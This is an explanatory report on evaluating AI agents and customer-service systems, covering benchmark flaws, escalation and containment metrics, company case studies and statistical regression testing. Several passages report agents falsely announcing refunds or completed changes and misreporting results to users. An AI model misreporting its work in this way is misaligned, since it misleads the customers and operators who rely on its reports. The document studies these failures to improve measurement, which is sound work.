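OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder alternative to SWE-bench Verified, and estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so they reject code that works. Others check too little and accept incomplete fixes.

The best models' scores on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. OpenAI no longer recommends using the benchmark.

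Wrongful rejections looked rarer in METR's study. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and found a valid fix for only one of those issues. But with so few issues, the true rate could be as high as about 19%.

Li and colleagues found a different problem, in which the check scored the agent against an instruction that the user hadn't given. They took 74 browser tasks with existing checks and had a language model play users of different ages, incomes and skill levels, who asked for the same things in their own words. The agent saw only the conversation, but the check still applied to the original task. Across nine models, average completion was 69% with the original instructions and 44% with these simulated users.

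In 59.9% of the runs that lost points, the agent was at fault because it acted on the user's request but got some of it wrong. In another 11.2%, the user had asked for a draft or a chance to review first, and the check recorded a failure when the agent stopped there as requested. One retired user, for example, wanted to confirm a fixed price before an offer went out to a freelancer. The agent stopped without sending the offer, and the user rated it five out of five, but the task counted as failed.

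The problem is larger for tasks that change something, such as sending an email or ordering food. Of the 343 runs that lost points on these tasks, 138 (40%) stopped at the user's request. The published counts imply that agents completed about 38% of action tasks for these users, and counting the requested stops as successes would raise this to 49%.

On action tasks, the simulated users first judged what the agent had delivered, then judged again after learning what had changed on the site.

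| Action runs that the check scored as failed | Judged done at first | Judged done after checking the site | Average rating, before and after (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 800 failed runs | 56% | 27% | 3.55 → 2.39 |
| 138 stops that the user had requested | 62% | 7% | 3.69 → 1.86 |
| 205 other runs that lost points | 46% | 27% | 3.25 → 2.42 |

In the other 205 runs, users often corrected a false impression by checking the site. Before checking, they thought the task was done in 55% of runs where the agent had misreported the result and 41% of runs where its report was accurate. An operator that relies on customers to confirm completion should therefore ask them after they have had a chance to see the result.

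The drop from 62% to 7% has another cause. The model playing the user still had the original instruction to send the offer or place the order. When shown that nothing had changed on the site, it usually judged the task unfinished, even though it had asked the agent to stop. Li and colleagues therefore treat the first rating as the better measure of whether the agent served the user. These ratings are only a rough guide to what people would think, since two human annotators matched the simulated user's first rating exactly only about 37% of the time, though they were usually within one point.

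A fixed check can also penalise an agent for asking questions. When the researchers made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting, its completion rate on action tasks with the original instructions fell from 58% to 47%. The simulated users' answers had added conditions to the original task. An operator that chose agents by such a score might select ones that don't consult their users. To avoid this, the check has to match what the user authorised. If the user asked for a draft, success means that a draft exists and the agent has sent nothing.

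### Where completion rates work well

Completion rates are most useful when an operator can specify the correct end state in advance. For a refund, the correct end state is that the right amount went to the right card once and nothing else changed.

A good check is especially valuable when a system fails badly. Suppose the connection to the payment system fails and no refunds go through, but the agent keeps announcing them. The completion rate based on the agent's own account would still be 78%, and 92% of conversations would still end normally. The rate based on payment records would fall from 76% to 14%, because only the correct refusals would count as complete.

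Completion rates can also show fairly small differences between versions. With 1,000 refund requests for each version and rates near 76%, the margin of error on the difference is just under four percentage points, so the retailer could probably detect an improvement of five or six points. METR has doubts about what benchmark scores mean, but it does not advise against using benchmarks to compare models.

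Test requests should resemble those of the operator's own users, because the models' ranking can depend on who is asking. In Li and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked second of the nine models on the original instructions but seventh when the simulated users were older adults.

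## What does an escalation to a human reveal?

Many completion rules count a conversation that passes to a human as unfinished, although handing it over may have been the best thing the AI system could do. Suppose one customer disputes a $900 charge and needs somebody with the authority to approve the refund, while another wants a tracking number that the system could have looked up. If both reach staff, they count equally toward the escalation rate, so the rate alone doesn't show whether the system hands over the right cases.

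### Two systems with the same rate

Suppose the retailer tries two systems on 1,000 conversations each. Reviewers read every conversation and decide that 200 in each trial needed a human, because the system either couldn't solve the problem or lacked the authority to.

| | Needed a human | Didn't need one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A: escalated | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| System A: contained | 20 | 780 | 800 |
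| System B: escalated | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| System B: contained | 140 | 660 | 800 |

Both systems have an escalation rate of 20% and a containment rate of 80%, but A escalates 90% of the conversations that need a human, while B escalates 30%. Escalating 200 conversations at random would include about 20% of those that need a human, so B is only slightly better than chance. B leaves 140 customers without the help they need, and it could have handled 70% of the conversations it passes to staff.

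The rate depends on three quantities:

escalation rate = n × c + (1 − n) × f

Here n is the share of conversations that need a human, c is the share of those that the system escalates (its catch rate), and f is the share of the other conversations that it escalates needlessly. For A, this gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.20. For B, it gives 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.175 = 0.20. The retailer sees only the overall escalation rate, so it can't calculate the catch rate. If the escalation rate falls next month, fewer customers may need a human, or the system may be making fewer needless escalations or missing more of the customers who need one.

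### What else moves the rate

A courier strike can raise the escalation rate by bringing harder requests, but most of the other influences are under the operator's control.

The easiest way to lower the escalation rate is to make people harder to reach. Suppose all of A's escalations start with the customer clicking a button, and the retailer moves that button behind three menus. If 80 of the 200 customers give up, the escalation rate falls from 20% to 12% and containment rises to 88%. If nine in ten of those 80 needed a human, the same proportion as in all of A's escalations, the catch rate falls from 90% to 54%.

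Staffing has a similar effect. Suppose a retailer would escalate 20% of requests if staff were always available. If it connects customers to staff only during office hours and receives 30% of its requests at other times, the rate would fall to 14%. Long queues also make some customers hang up before anyone answers. These customers count as escalated if the log records a handover when the transfer starts, but not if it records one only when a human picks up.

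The escalation rate also depends on the rules for when the system must hand over. If the retailer lets its system approve refunds of up to $100 instead of $50, fewer conversations need a manager's approval and the rate falls, though the system is no more accurate. It therefore helps to record whether each handover came from the customer's request, the system's own decision or a fixed rule. A jump in rule-based handovers is expected just after a policy change, but a jump in customers' requests is a reason to read some transcripts.

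### Containment and resolution

A containment rate counts customers who gave up as successes. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, makes this point in a heading: "A customer who disappears looks like a win".

A resolution rate is the share of interactions in which the customer's problem was solved. In the retailer's original month of 10,000 interactions, 8,000 never reached a human. The reviewer with unlimited time would have found correct and complete outputs in 5,200 of the 6,500 finished tasks and 600 of the 1,500 silent departures. The system therefore solved 5,800 problems without a human, or 58%, which is 22 points below the containment rate of 80%. If the system became so tiresome that another 500 customers left before reaching a human, containment would rise to 85%.

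Vendors of customer-service AI choose their own definitions, so they can make very different claims from the same month of logs. Suppose again that 1,000 of the silent customers left right after the greeting and 1,200 of the escalated customers asked for a human in their first message.

| What a vendor might report | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Containment, leaving out customers who asked for a human at once | 8,000 ÷ 8,800 | 91% |
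| Containment, all interactions | 8,000 ÷ 10,000 | 80% |
| Containment, leaving out customers who left after the greeting | 7,000 ÷ 9,000 | 78% |
| Tasks finished under the retailer's rule | 6,500 ÷ 10,000 | 65% |
| Problems solved without a human | 5,800 ÷ 10,000 | 58% |

A vendor could advertise any of these as the share of requests that its AI "handles", so a vendor that claims 91% may have no better a product than one that claims 65%. The vendors may also serve different kinds of business, such as shoe shops and mortgage lenders. To compare them, the retailer would have to send each a random share of its own customers and use the same rule to decide which requests count as handled.

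### Escalation as selective answering

Machine-learning researchers call the choice between answering and handing over "selective prediction". The model answers when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. For a customer-service system, coverage is roughly the containment rate.

Confidence is a number from 0 to 1. A developer can get it by prompting the model for the probability that its answer is correct, by checking how often repeated attempts give the same answer, or by training a second model to predict errors. The operator then sets a threshold, and the system hands every case below it to a human. The invented system below would get 200 of 1,000 requests wrong if it answered them all.

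| Lowest confidence at which it answers | Requests answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 8 | 40% | 2% |
| 0.85 | 600 | 28 | 60% | 4.7% |
| 0.70 | 800 | 76 | 80% | 9.5% |
| No threshold | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |

A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage, and the lower the curve, the better the system is at choosing which cases to keep. At 80% coverage, this system has a risk of 9.5%. A and B also escalate 20% of their conversations, so their coverage is the same. If every contained customer who needed a human got a wrong answer, A's risk would be 2.5% (20 of 800) and B's would be 17.5%.

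The best threshold depends on costs. Suppose a human conversation costs the retailer $6, a wrong answer costs it $40, and staff always get things right. The system should then hand over any request with more than a 15% chance of error, because 0.15 × $40 = $6. That means a threshold of 0.85 and an escalation rate of 40%. If staff become scarce and a human conversation comes to cost $12, the best threshold falls to 0.70. The escalation rate halves to 20% and the share of wrong answers doubles, even though the model hasn't changed.

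A system that is confident in its wrong answers escalates too few conversations. For example, a second model might also get 200 of the 1,000 requests wrong if it answered them all, but report a confidence of at least 0.95 on 950 requests, including 180 of those 200. With a threshold of 0.85, it hands over at most 50 conversations. Even if it hands over all 50, an escalation rate of 5% makes it look competent, although about 19% of the answers it gives are wrong (180 of 950).

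A higher threshold would help the retailer if wrong answers tend to come with a confidence of 0.96 and right ones 0.99, because the scores are then too high but still tend to rank right answers above wrong ones. If right and wrong answers come with the same confidence, every threshold leaves the risk at about 19%, and stricter ones only send more good cases to staff. The retailer would then need another signal, such as a check against the payment records. No threshold on an agent's own confidence will make it escalate if it behaves like the one that missed a T-shirt order and still reported the changes as complete.

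### Requests for a manager

The best field evidence on escalation comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer-support agents as they gained access, at different times, to an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies to the agents instead of replacing them, so an escalation was a customer's attempt to get past the agent to a manager.

Before the assistant was introduced, customers asked for a manager in about 6% of agents' chats. Afterwards, these requests gradually fell by almost 25%, or about 15 per 1,000 chats. The decline seemed larger for less skilled and less experienced agents, but those estimates are noisy.

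Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted customers' requests for a manager because they had no data on actual escalations and considered requests a better measure of customers' confidence in an agent. Another advantage is that a shortage of managers doesn't directly lower the number of requests. However, the count misses customers who leave without asking.

The fall in requests probably reflects how agents treated customers more than how many problems they solved. Agents resolved 15% more issues per hour, but mainly because they worked faster and handled more chats at once. The share of chats they resolved rose only slightly. Customers' messages became much more positive, by half a standard deviation, and the firm had designed the assistant's suggestions to be empathetic. An operator who saw only the fall in requests might have assumed that many more customers were getting their problems solved.

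*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between the quality of service and whether problems were solved, in a randomised experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. The experiment gave some human agents an AI assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions. These agents finished chats sooner and got higher ratings, but the share of customers who came back with the same issue within three days didn't change significantly. Among the agents with the best previous ratings, the assistant lowered ratings and increased these repeat contacts. These agents spent more time away from each chat and replied more slowly, possibly because the assistant disrupted how they handled several customers at once.

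### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example of a business that handed much of its customer service to AI. OpenAI, whose models Klarna used, lists results from the assistant's first month in 2024 on a promotional page titled *Klarna*. The assistant had 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers were about as satisfied with it as with human agents and finished their errands in under two minutes instead of 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

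The list contains neither an escalation rate nor a resolution rate. The two-thirds figure is the share of chats the assistant took part in, and it would be the same if the assistant had passed half of them to staff. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant, found that it quoted documents exactly and then quickly passed him to a human. "It acts basically as a filter to get to customer support," he wrote, though he praised it for not making things up. This was only one person's test, but the system he describes could take part in most chats while leaving the difficult work to people.

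The figure of 700 agents also suggests that many of the conversations replaced little human work. Seven hundred agents work about 112,000 hours a month, or about three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. This could be less than 11 minutes because agents handle several chats at once, but also because the assistant passed on some conversations or customers abandoned them. The equal satisfaction scores are also hard to interpret, because if the assistant kept the simple requests and humans got the rest, it could have done worse than a human would have done on the same requests.

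In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that the company began recruiting so that customers could always talk to a human.

Klarna's renewed investment in human support is weak evidence that its assistant gave bad answers. Siemiatkowski, the chief executive, published no measure of quality, and since his remedy was to invest in human support, the problem may have been that customers couldn't easily reach a capable person. The change was also small at first. Klarna had taken on two freelance agents under the new scheme, and a spokesperson described the company as "very much still AI-first". By November Siemiatkowski claimed that the assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved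 $60 million, according to GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). Like most of the 2024 figures, these measure volume and cost.

ITPro reported that Siemiatkowski has also called human customer service "a VIP thing". If a company gives valued customers a quicker route to a person, its escalation rate will depend partly on how many valued customers it has.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia misjudged its call volumes when it announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. But the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, a notice to its members, reports that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer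 phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal.

In August the bank reversed the decision and apologised. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs weren't redundant. The union says managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for months.

Both sides' figures could be right. Suppose staff answered 50,000 calls a week, then the bot took over 2,000 of them while demand grew by 5,000. Staff would now answer 53,000 calls a week, which is 2,000 fewer than without the bot but 3,000 more than before. The 2,000 calls are only about nine a day for each of the 45 jobs, which seems few for a full-time call-centre worker.

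The public statements don't show whether the bot worked well. Calls may have risen for reasons unrelated to the bot, or because people it had failed to help called again. To find out, the bank would have had to track how many of the bot's callers phoned back about the same problem.

### When users interrupt agents

With software agents, escalation happens when the user interrupts the agent's work or the agent stops to ask the user a question. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often each occurs in Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

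New users, with around 10 sessions of experience, interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.) Interruptions therefore don't simply measure bad work, because that would suggest Claude gets worse as people learn to use it.

More likely, experienced users supervise differently. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, so a new user who dislikes an action can refuse it without interrupting anything. New users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. People who let the agent run have to interrupt it when they see it going wrong. They may also give it harder tasks.

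Users interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, had stalled or was doing too much in 17%. In 7% they had already got enough help, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their minds about what they wanted. An operator who uses interruptions as a sign of poor quality should exclude these last three groups.

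Claude stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, and it stopped more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as a planning mode may affect the result. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches, which doesn't necessarily mean Claude was having difficulty.

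The finding shows that Claude hands back more decisions when tasks are harder, but not that these are the decisions it would have got wrong. Testing that would require making Claude continue in some cases where it would have stopped, and checking the outcome.

Fewer human interventions can accompany better work. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, so the success rate is weaker evidence than a verifiable check would provide.

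Low human involvement doesn't mean the work is easy or safe. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, humans had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them.

### Rules on access to a human

Lawmakers have begun to regulate how customers reach a person, which will change what escalation rates measure. California's governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026. The law requires large businesses to try in good faith to provide a human within 15 minutes when a customer asks for one, or else to book an appointment, according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). They must also disclose when a customer-service representative is a chatbot. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service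 Handoffs* (2026) reports that the rules apply from 1 January 2027.

The law's supporters were worried about customers being blocked from reaching a human, which makes containment look good. *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes customers caught in "chatbot purgatory", an endless loop of automated responses. It warns that this is especially harmful in urgent matters such as healthcare and disputed debts.

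Other governments are moving in the same direction:

- In the European Union, shoppers will soon have the right to ask for a human instead of a chatbot, according to Wilson, in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*.
- New York City has proposed rules that would require businesses to offer a simple way to reach a human representative, as Davy (2026), in *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law*, explains.
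- The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, would make companies disclose their use of AI in customer service and offer a transfer to a human in the United States, according to a summary by congress.wiki.

A company that had hidden its button will probably see escalations rise when it complies with the law. If system A's 80 discouraged customers could find the button again, the rate would go from 12% back to 20%, and a manager who didn't know about the law might conclude that the AI had got worse. Figures from before and after such a change are not comparable. A company that makes the button easy to find only in California could compare escalation rates there and elsewhere to estimate roughly how many customers had wanted a human and failed to get one.

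The California rule also makes the definition of an escalation more important. A customer might ask for a person at 2:00, get an appointment for the next morning and miss the call. Depending on the definition, that is an escalation, a contained conversation or an abandoned one. If the operator logged separate times for the request, the offer and the conversation with a person, it could calculate any of these rates and see how long people waited.

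### Auditing both groups

To measure how well a system escalates, somebody has to review a random sample of the conversations it handed over and another of those it kept. The handovers alone can reveal needless escalations but not missed ones. An operator might still review only the handovers, because staff already see them and complain about the needless ones. That operator would keep making the system escalate less often, without ever seeing the customers who needed a human and didn't get one.

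Suppose systems A and B each handle 10,000 conversations in a month and escalate 2,000 of them. For each system, reviewers check 100 escalated conversations and 300 contained ones.

| | Escalated sample: needed a human | Contained sample: needed a human | Estimate for the month | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 of 100 | 8 of 300 | 1,800 caught, about 210 missed | 89% |
| System B | 30 of 100 | 52 of 300 | 600 caught, about 1,390 missed | 30% |

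The margin of error on each catch rate is seven or eight percentage points, so 400 reviews per system, or about 47 hours of work, are plenty to tell these two apart. The reviewers have to scale each sample up to the size of its group before combining them. If they just added up the samples for B, they would get a catch rate of 37% (30 of 82 cases), which is too high because escalated conversations make up a larger share of the sample than of the month's conversations.

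Reviewers need a written rule for what counts as needing a human. The retailer's rule might be that a case needs a human if the system could not have given a correct and complete response with its tools and permissions. Cases where the customer asks for a person but the system could solve the problem need a separate category, because the new laws may require the retailer to connect the customer anyway. Reviewers should also see escalated conversations only up to the handover, with the transfer message removed. Otherwise they may assume that a case needed a human because it was escalated.

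The audit should also record how many messages passed between the first sign that a human was needed and the handover. A system that hands over a disputed charge after 25 messages has correctly escalated the case but wasted the customer's time.

Silent departures should make up a larger share of the reviews than of the conversations, because 60% of them were failures in the retailer's original month, compared with 20% of the finished tasks. A transcript that stops partway is hard to judge, so the reviewer may have to check the order records or contact the customer. Before the manual review, the retailer can also search every contained conversation for phrases such as "speak to a person" to find customers who may have asked for a human and never reached one.

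## How does comparison with a known-good set detect decline?

If a monthly audit of live conversations finds more failures than before, customers may simply have made harder requests. A known-good set, also called a golden set, rules that out, but the AI's score on it can still fall because of a scoring mistake, an outdated answer or chance.

### Building the set and running it

The procedure has eight steps:

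1. Draw a random sample of real requests, and add rare ones where a mistake would be costly.
2. Have someone who knows the policies approve an output for each request, or write down what any acceptable output must do.
3. Give the set a version number and keep the old versions.
4. Hold part of the set back, so that nobody uses it while improving the system.
5. Run the accepted system on the set several times. The average score is the baseline.
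6. Run the set again after every change to the system, and also on a schedule.
7. Compare the new results with the baseline case by case.
8. Read the cases that changed, and find the cause before calling it a decline.

According to *Golden dataset evaluation*, a guide from the monitoring software company Langfuse, the approved output usually starts as the system's own answer, which an expert then corrects. This saves time, but an expert who reads the system's answer first may accept a plausible mistake, as the programmers working with Copilot did. The expert can reduce that risk by looking up the policy before reading the answer. Langfuse considers 20 to 50 reviewed cases enough to catch gross failures and recommends 100 to 1,000 for a full set. It prefers 100 varied cases to 1,000 near-duplicates, because twenty versions of one question would give that question twenty times the weight.

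The cases should be as messy as real ones. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a system that filters out false alarms from a tool that searches code for leaked passwords and keys. Because its test cases kept some of the clutter of real code, the team found that a model may assess the wrong string when several that look like passwords are close together. The team also learned not to treat past decisions as correct answers. A developer may dismiss a correct alert because she has already replaced the password. Similarly, the retailer's staff may close a ticket because the customer stopped replying.

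GitHub's team reran its tests after every meaningful change and changed one major thing at a time. If the retailer swaps its model and rewrites its prompt on the same day and the score falls, it won't know which change to undo. Scheduled runs matter too, because the company that hosts the model may change it without telling customers.

The test also has to use the same settings as the live system. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small model on medical advice, some of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its test answers looked normal even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model behaved steadily worse as the harmful share rose. An operator that turns reasoning off therefore needs a new baseline.

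Sometimes a score drops because of the software running the model rather than the model itself. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested models that engineers had compressed to make them cheaper to run. One compressed model scored 18%, compared with 57% for the original. The drop was much smaller when the researchers checked the model with different software, which suggested a bug in the program they had used to run it.

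### Scoring the answers

Suppose the approved answer to a customer's question is "You can return unworn shoes within 30 days for a full refund." The table shows how three new answers score under four methods. Word overlap, a simple measure of similarity, is the share of the approved answer's 12 words that appear in the new answer. The last column shows the scores an LLM judge would give if it had the returns policy and applied it correctly.

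| New answer | Exact match | Contains "unworn" and "30 days" | Word overlap | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: "We'll give you all your money back if the shoes are unworn and you send them within 30 days." | fail | pass | 50% | pass |
| Wrong: "You can return worn shoes within 30 days for a full refund." | fail | fail | 92% | fail |
| Wrong: "You can return unworn shoes within 30 days for a full refund, even from the final sale." | fail | pass | 100% | fail |

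Exact match rejects a correct answer if its wording differs from the approved one, so it suits outputs with only one right form, such as an order number or an amount of money. Langfuse's sample code is slightly more lenient because it accepts any output that contains the approved answer. But the approved answer in its example is a two-sentence explanation of how to cancel a subscription, and a reply that gave the same steps in other words would still fail. If the retailer used this method and moved to a model with a different writing style, its pass rate could fall sharply without any decline in quality.

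Similarity scores allow for rewording, but here they rank both wrong answers above the correct one. More advanced versions compare meaning instead of words and would do better on the first answer, but they can still give a high score to a sentence that differs from the approved one in one crucial word.

Checking for required properties works well when a reviewer can list what matters. The list should include things the answer must not say, or the check will miss added falsehoods like the one about the final sale. For actions, the best property to test is the end state, such as whether the right refund exists.

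An LLM judge handles free text best, though it makes mistakes. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, tested a judge that rated answers from 1 to 7. On hard mathematics and programming problems, it gave correct answers an average of 6.07 and wrong ones 2.45. When it rated the same answers twice, the two scores matched 86% of the time and never differed by more than one point. Most of the noise came from the model under test, which answered differently each time, so adding cases would have helped more than finding a more consistent judge.

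Whatever the method, a person should read the new failures before anyone acts on them. If a failed answer turns out to be valid, the retailer can widen the pass criteria and use them to rescore the baseline outputs.

### When a difference is not a decline

Some outputs change even when nobody has changed the system. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, which can lead a model to produce a different word. Kaplan ran one model on two machines with all deliberate randomness switched off, and its outputs diverged after a few hundred tokens.

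These differences can also change whether an answer is right. Kübler and colleagues reran a model on about 25,000 test cases with exactly the same command. About 330 results (1.3%) flipped between pass and fail, but nearly as many flipped one way as the other, so the overall score moved by only 0.02 percentage points. Changing the hardware or software flipped up to 2.8% of results, again without a significant decline.

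The number of flips is a poor measure of decline. Two compressed versions of the same model had almost equal flip rates, of 8.7% and 9.0%. One was as accurate as the original because it gained as many correct answers as it lost. The other lost more than it gained, and its accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

### How large a drop can 200 cases reveal?

The retailer's system passed 95% of its original 200 cases. Suppose the retailer has since replaced some easy cases with harder ones, and the system now passes 180, or 90%. If the cases are a random sample of requests, the standard error, which is the typical error due to chance, is:

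√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200) = 2.1 percentage points

A drop from 90% to 87% would mean 300 more failures a month among 10,000 requests. But if the retailer treats the two runs as unrelated samples, the standard error of the difference is about three points, as large as the drop. The retailer could distinguish a drop from chance only if it were about six points or more.

The retailer could use more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 87%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it would need:

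(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.87 × 0.13) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,770 cases per run

In this formula, 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and 0.84 sets the chance of detection. Detecting a drop half as large would require roughly four times as many cases.

Comparing the runs case by case is much cheaper. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired approach for comparing models on the same questions. Here is how a drop from 180 to 174 might look:

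| | Passes now | Fails now |
|---|---|---|
| Passed at baseline | 170 | 10 |
| Failed at baseline | 4 | 16 |

McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the 14 cases that changed, because the other 186 don't help show which version is better. If the two versions were equally good, each changed case would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. Ten or more of the 14 would then be losses 9% of the time, so this drop could easily be chance. With 600 cases and the same percentages, there would be 30 losses and 12 gains, and 30 or more losses would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time.

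The paired test needs fewer cases because it ignores the differences in difficulty between requests. If the system loses 5% of cases and gains 2%, the number required is:

(1.96 × √0.07 + 0.84 × √0.0691)² ÷ 0.03² ≈ 610

The 0.07 is the total share of flips, and 0.0691 is that share minus the square of the three-point drop. Testing only for declines would reduce the requirement to about 480 cases. With 200 cases, the paired test would detect the drop only about a third of the time, or half the time if it tested only for declines.

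With enough cases, paired tests can find very small drops. Kübler and colleagues detected a loss of 0.3 points using about 20,000 cases. They also found a way to shorten a test by removing questions on which a model's result is stable. They ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions, with some randomness added, and its result never changed on 5,604 of them. Removing those nearly halved the set but kept 86% to 89% of the flips in results that two compressed versions produced.

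Langfuse, by contrast, advises against retiring a case just because the system keeps passing it. Each recommendation suits a different purpose. A shorter set is good for comparing many slightly different versions of the system. But the system can start failing a question it has always answered correctly if the connection to the order database breaks, so the retailer should keep such cases in its scheduled runs.

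### Declines in only one kind of request

An overall score can hide a decline that affects one kind of request. When Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour in an early run of his study of medical advice, the overall score did not change, but two of the seven had clearly shifted. If 20 of the retailer's 200 cases are about discounts and the system starts failing five of those, its overall score falls by only 2.5 percentage points, while its score on discounts falls by 25.

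Checking every category separately creates more chances for a false alarm. With 20 independent categories and a 5% risk for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. A simple correction is to divide the permitted risk by the number of tests, which here means testing each category at 0.25%. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correction.

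Kübler and colleagues suggest both a pooled test, which works best for a decline spread across all categories, and a test of the largest drop, which works best when only one category declines. The second test uses computer simulations to estimate the size of the largest drop expected by chance.

### No significant drop is not proof of stability

The fall from 180 to 174 was not significant, but the retailer can't conclude that quality held steady. The 95% interval for the change runs from a gain of about half a point to a loss of more than six points.

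To show that nothing important has changed, an operator must decide beforehand how large a drop it would tolerate, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. Statisticians call this an equivalence test, and it usually uses a 90% interval because it tests each end of the range at 5%. Kaplan set the limit at 0.3 points on the seven-point scale and used 220 prompts. A model compressed to 4-bit precision passed, but a 3-bit version failed, losing 0.5 points on English prose and 1.1 on multi-step mathematics.

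### Why the baseline needs repeated runs

The standard error of 2.1 points describes how much the score would vary if the retailer drew a new random set of 200 cases each time. But the retailer uses the same cases, so the variation between its runs comes only from the system's changing answers. That could be much smaller, as three systems with the same average show:

| How the system handles the 200 cases | Average score | Typical variation between runs |
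|---|---|---|
| 180 always pass, 20 always fail | 90% | none |
| 160 always pass, 40 pass half the time | 90% | 1.6 points |
| Each case passes 90% of the time | 90% | 2.1 points |

A single run can't distinguish these systems because any of them might score 90%. The retailer has to run the same version repeatedly to find out how much its score normally varies.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which is variation in a model's answers, from data noise, which is variation due to the choice of questions. Prediction noise was larger in most of the comparisons studied, so averaging repeated runs helps considerably. On a programming test with 164 questions and models that solve about half of them, an unpaired comparison of single runs needs a gap of 11 points to be significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging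 repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

For the system in the middle row of the table, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.2 points. If the retailer averages five runs of each version, the standard error falls to one point, and the retailer can detect a three-point drop on these 200 cases.

That conclusion applies only to these cases. Five runs of 200 cases are not equivalent to 1,000 different cases, because they don't show how the system would handle requests outside the set. To estimate how much quality has fallen for all its customers, the retailer has to allow for data noise too. Rewordings of a question aren't independent cases either. Kaplan asked many of his questions in six ways, but treated each group of six as one independent case when calculating his margins of error.

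Before relying on the comparison, the retailer can test it on two batches of runs from the same version, which should differ only by noise. Kaplan did this for the judge's ratings and got a difference of −0.05, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.08. A clear difference would have indicated a fault in the procedure.

### Control charts for scheduled runs

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable for a single release. If the retailer ran it every night, it would get a false alarm about once every 20 nights. Factories that measure their products continually have the same problem and use control charts to deal with it.

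The simplest control chart, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a result is more than three standard deviations from the baseline. If repeated runs show a baseline of 180 passes and a standard deviation of three, the alarm goes off below 171 or above 189. This catches sudden failures but is slow to detect a small, lasting decline.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small shortfalls over time. For declines, the retailer calculates this every night:

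new sum = the larger of 0 and [old sum + (180 − passes) ÷ 3 − 0.5]

Dividing by 3 expresses the shortfall in standard deviations. Subtracting 0.5 stops ordinary fluctuations from building up. The sum can't go below zero, so good nights long ago don't hide a recent decline. The alarm goes off when the sum exceeds 5.

| Night | Passes out of 200 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | 0 |
| 2 | 178 | 0.17 |
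| 3 | 176 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 177 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 174 | 3.00 |
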